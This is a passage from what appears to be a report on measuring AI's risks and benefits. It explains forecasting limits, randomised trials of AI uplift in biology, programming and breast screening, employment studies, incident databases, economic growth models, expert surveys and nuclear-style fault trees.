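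Forecasts of real AI risks are even harder to test, because the risks are not independent. An epidemic, a power grid collapse or a loss of control caused by AI may all depend on the same few facts about how capable the systems become and how well people control them. Three hundred questions about such events could therefore amount to only a few separate tests. Years without a disaster also provide less evidence about future risk than they would for a stable hazard such as earthquakes, because next year's AI systems will be more capable than this year's.

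Differences between such small probabilities have little effect on the Brier score. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% would score 0.12 worse than the experts' 8.6%. Forecasters who give disasters a 1% chance and those who give them 0.1% would differ by that much in total only after about 1,200 questions on which no disaster happened. A good overall score is therefore mostly evidence of judgement about fairly likely events, and a forecaster can get one while being wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of catastrophes.

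### AI systems as forecasters

On ordinary short-term questions, AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). By "parity" it meant that the difference was not statistically significant. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

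The tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus support the same conclusion. Wilson shows that a team of the best programs trailed the professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, and that the gap almost closed that summer. People still have some advantage when compared individually, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual program.

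This progress, too, came sooner than forecasters expected. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the superforecasters' own score on ForecastBench by 2028. Five months later, the Institute announced that AI had matched that score, though it had not yet beaten it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticizes the Institute's summary of the survey for giving a very different impression from the full report. Good Judgment has a stake in the dispute because it certifies superforecasters. Still, success on one benchmark need not carry over to other questions, and Alexander thinks researchers still have to measure the drop in accuracy on less conventional ones.

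For a regulator, forecasting programs mainly save money and time. A team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, while a program can make thousands of forecasts and revise them whenever new evidence arrives. This makes it practical to track many near-term indicators, such as cybercrime losses or the next year's benchmark scores, and to correct any bias that shows up in the results.

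AI helps much less with estimating the risk of catastrophe, because making more forecasts does not produce more outcomes to check them against. Testing a program's estimate of 0.1% requires as many disasters as testing a person's. Testing programs on past events is also unreliable, because their training data may include the outcomes. Many forecasting programs also run on the same few underlying models, which learned largely from human writing, so they could all repeat the same human mistake about AI. Agreement among a hundred such programs might therefore be little better evidence than a single program's forecast.

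## Measuring effects in experiments and early data

Experiments can provide, within months, some of the outcomes needed to check forecasts of AI's effects. Researchers have run randomised trials in which novices did laboratory work, programmers improved software and radiologists read breast scans, some with AI and some without. Nobody can run such a trial on a whole labour market, so economists who study employment rely on payroll and hiring records.

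### What a randomised trial measures

Uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system, compared with other tools. Nobody can observe it directly in one person, because the same person can't do a task for the first time both with AI and without it. A randomised trial gets round this by letting chance decide who has access to AI, then comparing the two groups:

average effect = average result with access − average result without access

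Because the groups were assigned at random, they differ in talent and motivation only by chance. Researchers show how much chance could have affected the result with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. Roughly speaking, they call a result statistically significant when this range excludes "no effect".

The result is an average for particular people using particular models on particular tasks. It measures the effect of having access to a model, which can differ from the effect of using it, since people may ignore a tool they have. Statistics from the trial alone can't establish whether the result would hold for other people, models and settings (its external validity).

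### A null result in biology

AI models do very well on written tests of virology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models also help beginners do laboratory work. Its 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to achieve it.

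The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to have access to the internet alone and 77 to have access to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

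The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The second possibility would also multiply the expected loss by 2.6, if everything else in the calculation stayed the same. A regulator would be wrong to read "no significant difference" as "no added risk". Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, the study would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

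The trial was still informative about absolute success rates. In a companion study, experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial's counts are compatible with a difference from about 9 points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group, so the forecast gain was too large. But the predicted ratio of the two success rates, 2.25, falls inside the trial's interval for that ratio. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was for everyone, and may or may not have overestimated how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances.

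Some of the secondary results favour AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of significance. It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but dropping people after randomisation can unbalance the groups, and with this many comparisons one may look significant by luck. After seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, which gave a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. I would probably trust this estimate more than the headline result if the researchers had planned the analysis in advance.

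Participants with AI also got further before failing, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But they struggled with DNA assembly, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells and a steady hand look like.

### Expected and measured speed in software

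Programming is a more favourable setting for AI because the whole job happens on a computer. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Randomising tasks instead of people let METR compare each developer's work with and without AI. This made it possible to detect an effect with a small group, but it did not make the 16 developers more representative of programmers in general.

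Before the trial, METR asked the developers and outside experts how AI would change the time a task took, and it asked the developers again afterwards. In August 2025 it began a second trial using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported on this trial the following February.

| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
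| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |
| Measured, second trial, original developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Measured, second trial, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

In early 2025, a task that took the developers an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but they believed afterwards that it had taken 48. This is a reason to distrust self-reported productivity figures. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 31% of French firms using generative AI said they had already seen productivity gains. That figure may be right, but it measures what managers believe.

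The second trial suggests that AI had begun to save time, though both intervals include no change. METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks from the trial, and one reported avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but 2 with it.

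Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and half the time on the other four. The true saving is 23%, but if she submits only the first six, the trial will show 5%. Because of this kind of selection, METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis, supports a similar view of how much selection could matter. Its estimated speed-up is about 6% for the whole sample and rises to 20% with values deliberately chosen to favour AI. The problem will grow as the tools improve, since the people who gain most from AI will be the least willing to give it up for an experiment.

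### A benefit measured directly

Breast screening suits a trial much better, because the task is narrow and hospitals already record the outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, according to Lund University, AI scored each scan for risk, used the score to send it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas.

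The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse than screening without AI by more than a margin chosen in advance, and the results met that test. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. In groups of about 53,000 women, that is roughly 82 cancers compared with 93, a difference that could be due to chance.

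The clearer gain was in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom screening correctly flagged, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly received a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists using AI caught more cancers without raising more false alarms, and they also had fewer scans to read.

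The sensitivity figures and the number of interval cancers imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Radiologists using AI found about 80 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening without harm from the delay, and a few might never have caused illness. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that AI improves detection than that it saves lives. The results may also differ in countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each scan, so AI would not replace a second reader.

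### Separating AI from other shocks to employment

Economists cannot randomly assign AI to occupations, so they compare occupations that AI could affect a lot with those it could hardly affect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other occupations, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

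This kind of comparison is a difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in exposed jobs − change in other jobs

The subtraction removes the effect of any shock that hits both kinds of job equally, such as a general recession. The remaining difference measures the effect of AI only if employment in the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. There is good reason to doubt this, because American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work may have made employers less willing to train beginners.

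Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these explanations one at a time. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or leaving out technology firms barely changes it, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it to 9 points. This could mean that the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education, or that AI is best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment wrongly removes part of AI's effect.

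National surveys show a weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and say they have not estimated a causal effect.

The comparison can also count the same worker twice. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and 100 of them move from exposed jobs to other jobs. Exposed jobs now employ 900 young people and other jobs 1,100, which is a gap of 18%, although nobody is out of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found that the rate of switching had not changed meaningfully, so it does not explain the gap they measured. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data fell by only about 2%, but it grew in every older age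 group.

French data show a similar pattern in hiring. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports on a study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris. Between November 2022 and March 2026, the study found, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The 28% fall is not directly comparable with the American result because it measures hires rather than jobs, and departures from permanent jobs in the exposed occupations also fell, by 23%. If employers with 1,000 young workers used to hire 200 and lose 200 each year, they would now hire 144 and lose 154, so their young workforce would shrink by only 1% a year.

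In *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that total employment did not differ significantly between firms using AI intensively and other firms. Comparing firms tracks actual AI use more closely than comparing occupations does. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and if growing firms adopt it sooner, their growth could hide job losses caused by AI.

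MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in Canada. Slower adoption of AI may help explain the difference. Liang (2026), in *How AI is changing the workplace*, cites a figure that 35.9% of Canadian workers had used generative AI at work in the past year, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite American estimates approaching 50%. Surveys define use differently, so this can be only a partial explanation.

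The American, French and Canadian results conflict less than headlines suggest. They measure headcount, permanent contracts and hiring respectively, so all three can be accurate, but none isolates AI's effect. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that research cannot yet determine the total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest. Employers could provide more convincing evidence by introducing AI to their offices at different times, in random order.

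### Why the results do not scale up

A trial of AI can be out of date by the time its results are published. The biology trial's last session was in August 2025, and the results came out six months later. If the length of biology tasks that models could handle had doubled every four months, as in METR's trend for software, it would have almost tripled in that time. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced systems.

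Trials that record where people get stuck are much more useful for predicting the next model's effect than trials that record only who finished. A model can help with most steps of an attack without producing more complete successes, so a null result is weak evidence of what will happen once a model gets past the remaining obstacle. In the biology trial, one such obstacle was wrong DNA sequences, which developers can fix in software, though poor manual skills are harder to fix.

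The participants also differed from real attackers. They worked alone, only during study hours, and could not ask an expert for help. A determined group could work for years and recruit a biologist, but it would have to obtain materials and equipment without attracting attention, which the trial did not test. Even if the participants were typical, the average gain of 1.4-fold could mislead. It might reflect a small gain for everyone or a large gain for a few people, and the danger may come from the few who gain most.

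Even the largest trials can miss very rare harms. If none of n people suffers a certain harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. So even if AI had caused no cases of some injury among the roughly 53,000 women screened with it, the true rate could still be 1 in 18,000. That rate might be acceptable for a cancer test, but among a billion weekly chatbot users it would mean more than 55,000 injuries a week.

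A firm can gain less from AI than its individual workers do. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but code review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than those gains. A trial that measures only how long one programmer takes to finish a task would miss most of these problems.

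Prices and competition change the result again. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each piece of software by 20%. If customers respond to lower prices by ordering 10% more software, employers need 12% fewer programmers (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88). If customers order 40% more, employers need 12% more programmers. No trial of individual programmers could distinguish between these outcomes, because customers don't change their orders when a few dozen people work faster.

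### What incident reports add

Incident databases collect cases in which AI has caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports that people submit and editors check, while the OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in the news. These records cover the actions of real criminals and companies, as well as faults that nobody thought to test for. One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm is possible, and it can give researchers a new scenario to study.

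The number of reports is a poor measure of how often harm occurs:

reports = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

If reports of AI incidents double while use triples and the share of incidents reported stays the same, incidents per use have fallen by a third. Reports could also double because journalists became twice as interested in AI, with no change in danger. Few incident databases have reliable figures for use, and none can directly count the incidents that nobody reported.

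Incident reports miss some kinds of harm more than others. A fake video of a politician attracts journalists, but a person wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may never learn that AI was involved. Companies have reasons to keep failures quiet, criminals rarely disclose their tools, and news in widely spoken languages is easier to find. Gradual harms, such as loss of skill, may never produce an event to report. Incident reports also leave out benefits, so judging technologies against a standard of zero incidents would make almost any widely used one look harmful.

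Analysts can sometimes estimate how many incidents went unrecorded from the overlap between two lists. If one database has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 50 appear in both, the second contains a quarter of the incidents in the first. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, the total is about 600. This works only if the lists are independent. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers will overlap too much, and the estimate will be too low. Mandatory reporting by developers and hospitals would provide a more independent list, and it would be more useful if they also had to report how often people used the system.

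## Estimating economic and social gains with growth models and conditional forecasts

A trial can show how much time AI saves on one kind of work. Economists use growth models to estimate what such savings would do for a whole country, and their results vary widely. Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over ten years. Anton Korinek has modelled an economy in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year, over 250 times as much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an OECD estimate between the two, of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year.

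Much of this gap arises because the two economists assume different technologies. Acemoglu asked what AI much like that of 2024 would do within a decade, while Korinek asked what AI would do if it could perform nearly all human work. But economists who assume the same technology can still disagree by a factor of ten or more.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem. It states that when part of an economy becomes slightly more efficient, total productivity rises by that part's share of output times its cost saving:

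productivity gain = share of output affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of work, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Experiments suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the total cost of the affected tasks would fall by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years.

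Changing the inputs one at a time, and then together, gives:

| Assumption | Share affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| AI can help with twice as much work | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| Savings are twice as large | 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| Firms use AI wherever it can help | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28 |
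| All three | 40% | 28.8% | 11.5% | 1.1 |

None of the changes is extreme, yet together they raise the estimate about seventeenfold. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 points a year. Acemoglu's inputs now look low, since they predate AI agents that can finish a week's programming. The estimated cost saving could be too high or too low, because experiments tend to use tasks that suit AI.

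Even with better inputs, the formula would still leave out new products and faster research, and it would hold only for small changes. When AI makes a task very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, so further savings matter less.

### Bottlenecks

The bottleneck model, which Aghion, Jones and Jones applied to AI, deals with large changes. It depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, and when it is one or above, no task is essential.

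If σ is 0.5 and all tasks matter equally:

output = 1 / (average of 1/amount across all tasks)

Suppose people and machines do 1 unit of every task, so that output is 1. If AI makes half the tasks unlimited, 1/amount falls to zero for those tasks and stays at 1 for the rest. The average falls to 0.5 and output doubles. If AI makes 95% of tasks unlimited, the average falls to 0.05 and output rises twentyfold. The general formula, where s is the automated tasks' initial share of output, is:

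output multiplied by (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Work done at a computer (a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

With σ at 0.5, output doubles each time the remaining share of tasks halves. Raising automation from zero to 50% of tasks doubles output, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. If AI took over another 5% of all tasks every year, output would grow by about 5% in the first year, 10% in the tenth and 100% in the nineteenth. Growth therefore accelerates even though automation proceeds at a constant pace.

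The history of computing offers some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that the computing power on a desk is now roughly 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed near 2% a year over that period because computers automated only some of the work.

The numbers in the table are for an economy in which people whose tasks AI takes over do not move to other tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assume that these people do move. If AI does 90% of tasks, ten times as many people and machines can work on each remaining task, so with σ at 0.5 output rises 100-fold instead of tenfold. The actual rise would probably be between the two, since an accountant can retrain as a nurse but needs years to do it.

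Economists also disagree about σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 and suggest that values below about a third are implausibly low. But those estimates measure substitution between labour and capital, which can be easier than substitution between tasks because firms can automate a task when wages rise.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might unfold. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060. The second simulation already looks too fast, because it starts with growth of 4.2%, well above the actual American rate.

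The slower simulation relies on weak data. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much work machines had taken over each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. Halving ChatGPT's figures cuts this to 0.1 points.

Even good data might not show where growth is heading. In the slower simulation, growth eventually explodes if machines can do every task, and falls towards 0.5% a year if some tasks always need people. The two paths are almost identical for the next 75 years.

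In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) uses the model to warn that harm from AI can come sooner than the benefits. Bottlenecks delay the benefits, but damaging one essential link can be enough to cause harm. For example, someone could use AI to hack the financial system before robots can build houses. This argument applies best to attacks that AI can carry out entirely on computers, since attacks that need laboratory work have their own bottlenecks.

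### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises to at least 30% above its previous peak. At that rate, the world economy would double about every 2.6 years. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by such growth this century.

Today a factory owner who keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines can replace people completely, which removes this limit. If each machine produces output worth half its cost every year, and its owners spend 60% of that on new machines, the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, ignoring wear. Growth speeds up if the machines also improve. Automating only research, as in the feedback loop in AI development, has a less certain effect because people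 would still limit production.

Research could add to the effect. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If doubling the stock of machines and AI workers raised output by more than 60%, doubling research effort as well would more than double output (1.25 × 1.6 = 2). The economy would then have more than twice as much to invest, and growth would accelerate.

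Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be to produce 30% growth if technology stood still. They estimate that computing power equal to a human brain would cost about $15,000 per AI worker. At that price, the economy in their model would grow 30% by investing about 20% of its output, a normal rate in Western countries. But matching the brain may take ten times as much computation. An AI worker would then cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. If computing prices kept halving every two and a half years, they would make up the tenfold difference in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

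A common objection is that land, energy and minerals would run out. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who doubts that the world has the resources for an economy thirty times its present size. Ordinary growth of 3.5% a year would produce one within a century. Trammell and Korinek reply with a model in which natural resources are fixed but always receive the same share of income:

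growth = rate of technological improvement / income share of fixed inputs

Today people are a fixed input too, so the share of fixed inputs is about two-thirds. If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 1.5%. Once machines can replace people, only natural resources are fixed. Their share is about 5%, so the same improvement in technology makes output grow by 20% a year. Scarcity therefore slows growth much less than the objection implies, provided the share stays near 5%. If resources proved hard to replace, their share would rise and growth would fall.

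A stronger objection is that the gains could be delayed. A 100-fold gain spread over a century adds only 4.7% a year, and it exceeds 30% a year only if it arrives within about 17 years. Regulation could cause some of this delay. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments would have strong economic and military reasons to allow AI. They point to England, which banned the export of important industrial machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s and failed to stop the technology from spreading. But smuggling a machine abroad is easier than opening an automated hospital against the law, so the example is more relevant to keeping AI from other countries than to limiting its use at home.

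These models give good reason to think that growth would be very fast if machines could cheaply replace people in nearly all work, including physical work. They are much less informative about whether or when machines will be able to do so. They also use equations fitted to growth of a few per cent a year to describe an economy that nobody has observed.

### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. They used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 like those of the LEAP panel. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and driverless taxis can go wherever human drivers can. In the rapid one, AI can also do years of research in months or days. The scenarios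 describe what AI can do, and participants had to judge how widely people would use it.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their median forecast for American growth across all scenarios was 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the first period and 1.7% in the second. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast for the late 2040s was 3.5% among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters and 5.3% among AI experts. Economists and AI experts combined gave about 4%.

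Growth of 3.5% sounds low for an economy in which machines outperform people at most tasks. Karger and colleagues calculate from the economists' forecasts that output in 2050 would be 25% higher with rapid progress than in the overall forecast. In the bottleneck model with σ at 0.5, unlimited productivity in a fifth of tasks would produce the same gain. The economists must therefore expect very slow adoption or unusually severe bottlenecks. Many cited electricity and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They may also have relied too heavily on the past, since the survey prominently displayed historical growth rates.

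The economists were far from certain, however. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would be 7% or more, and a one-in-ten chance that it would be 1% or less.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or the economy

Some economists think growth forecasts differ mainly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, instead traces most of the gap between economists and AI companies to bottlenecks. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts (a measure of their spread) into parts.

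Suppose Ann expects growth of 5% and Ben expects 3%. They might agree that growth will be 6% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and disagree only about how likely rapid progress is, with Ann giving it a 75% chance and Ben 25%. Or they might both give rapid progress a 50% chance and expect 2% growth without it, and disagree only about how much growth it would bring, with Ann expecting 8% and Ben 4%.

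Real forecasters disagree about both, and each is also unsure of their own forecast. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the variance divides as follows:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
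| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that experts differ mainly over what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less over how soon it will arrive. Disagreement about the economy contributes about fifty times as much to the differences between their forecasts as disagreement about AI progress.

The finding is useful, but the economists still disagree about AI despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a 17% chance or less, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. This disagreement adds little variance, partly because the calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, and partly because the economists think rapid progress would raise growth by only about one percentage point. If they thought it would raise growth by ten points, the same disagreement about its probability would add a hundred times as much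 variance. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two economists may imagine different AI systems when they read the same scenario, and the calculation would count that as disagreement about the economy.

The largest number in the table may matter most to a government. Better forecasts of AI progress would reduce these economists' uncertainty about growth only slightly, while evidence on how quickly firms adopt AI and which tasks hold them back could reduce it more.

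### Health, poor countries and life satisfaction

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a wider range of benefits in LEAP's Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from them in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. The median expert also expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 in the slow scenario and 95 in the rapid one.

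Like other conditional forecasts, these do not isolate the effect of AI. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would be decisive in the near term, because poverty and inadequate health systems, which are also bottlenecks, keep deaths high. A better malaria drug saves few lives where patients cannot reach a clinic, so some of the forecast gain may depend on whether AI makes poor countries richer.

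The panel expected rich countries to benefit more than poorer ones. If AI progressed rapidly, the median forecast for growth in 2050 was 5% in advanced economies, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and close to 6% in emerging and developing economies, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some panelists argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so poor countries could no longer use it to move workers from farms into better-paid jobs. The experts also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10% in advanced economies and 11% in developing ones.

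Panelists expected almost no change in how people rate their lives. The world average on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever the pace of AI progress. Panelists noted that the average had barely changed in response to the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic, so a flat average is weak evidence that AI would bring no benefit. The average also doesn't capture one of the largest gains in the survey, because someone saved from malaria by a new drug only adds one more rating to it.

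### What output statistics leave out

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the market value of what a country produces, which can be far below what people gain from it. In Wave 10, the median expert predicted that in 2026, American adults who use chatbots would want an average of about $450 a month to give them up. If a user pays $20 a month, the other $430 of value does not appear in GDP. For 100 million such users, the uncounted value would be over $500 billion a year, or nearly 2% of American output. That is several times the productivity gain Acemoglu calculated for a decade. But the $450 is a forecast of what people would say in a study, and a minority of heavy users raise the average.

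GDP can also rise when nobody is better off. A family that buys software to block AI-generated scams adds to GDP, even though it is no safer than it was before the scams began.

A government that used GDP alone to weigh the benefits of AI would also miss who receives the gains. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid progress to raise output in 2050 by 25% compared with their overall forecast, but to raise the median household's income by only 7%, from about $93,000 to $100,000. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71% in 2023, and the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, with roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, due to AI.

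## Modelling the steps from capability to harm

Growth models describe a whole economy, which suits gains that spread across millions of workplaces. A cyberattack or an engineered epidemic instead requires a particular series of events, and analysts can estimate the probability of each event. They start with evidence about a hazard, such as an AI model's score on a hacking test. They use it to calculate a distribution of harm, which gives, for example, the chance that one type of attack will cost more than $1 billion in a year.

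### Fault trees and event trees

Until the mid-1960s, American regulators argued that a nuclear reactor's physical barriers would contain even the worst accident, so they did not need probabilities. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were possible but very unlikely, as the research group SaferAI recounts in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary of its AI work. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the probabilities of such accidents using two kinds of diagram.

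A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events of which any one is enough. If the events are independent:

AND: p₁ × p₂

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

A hypothetical reactor loses cooling if the power grid and the backup generator both fail, or if a main pipe breaks. The grid fails in 10% of years, the generator fails to start 2% of the time, and the pipe breaks in 0.1% of years. Both power sources therefore fail in 0.2% of years, and adding pipe breaks brings the yearly probability of losing cooling to 0.3%. A second, independent generator would remove nearly two-thirds of that risk, while an unbreakable pipe would remove only a third.

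An event tree starts from one event and works forwards, with a branch at each safeguard. For example, a nuclear reactor might have a 10% chance of losing grid power each year. Its backup generator starts 98% of the time, which ends the danger. If the generator does not start, operators have a 90% chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. The probability that the grid, the generator and the operators all fail is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 5,000 a year. This reactor would not meet the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for core damage, which is below 1 in 10,000 a year.

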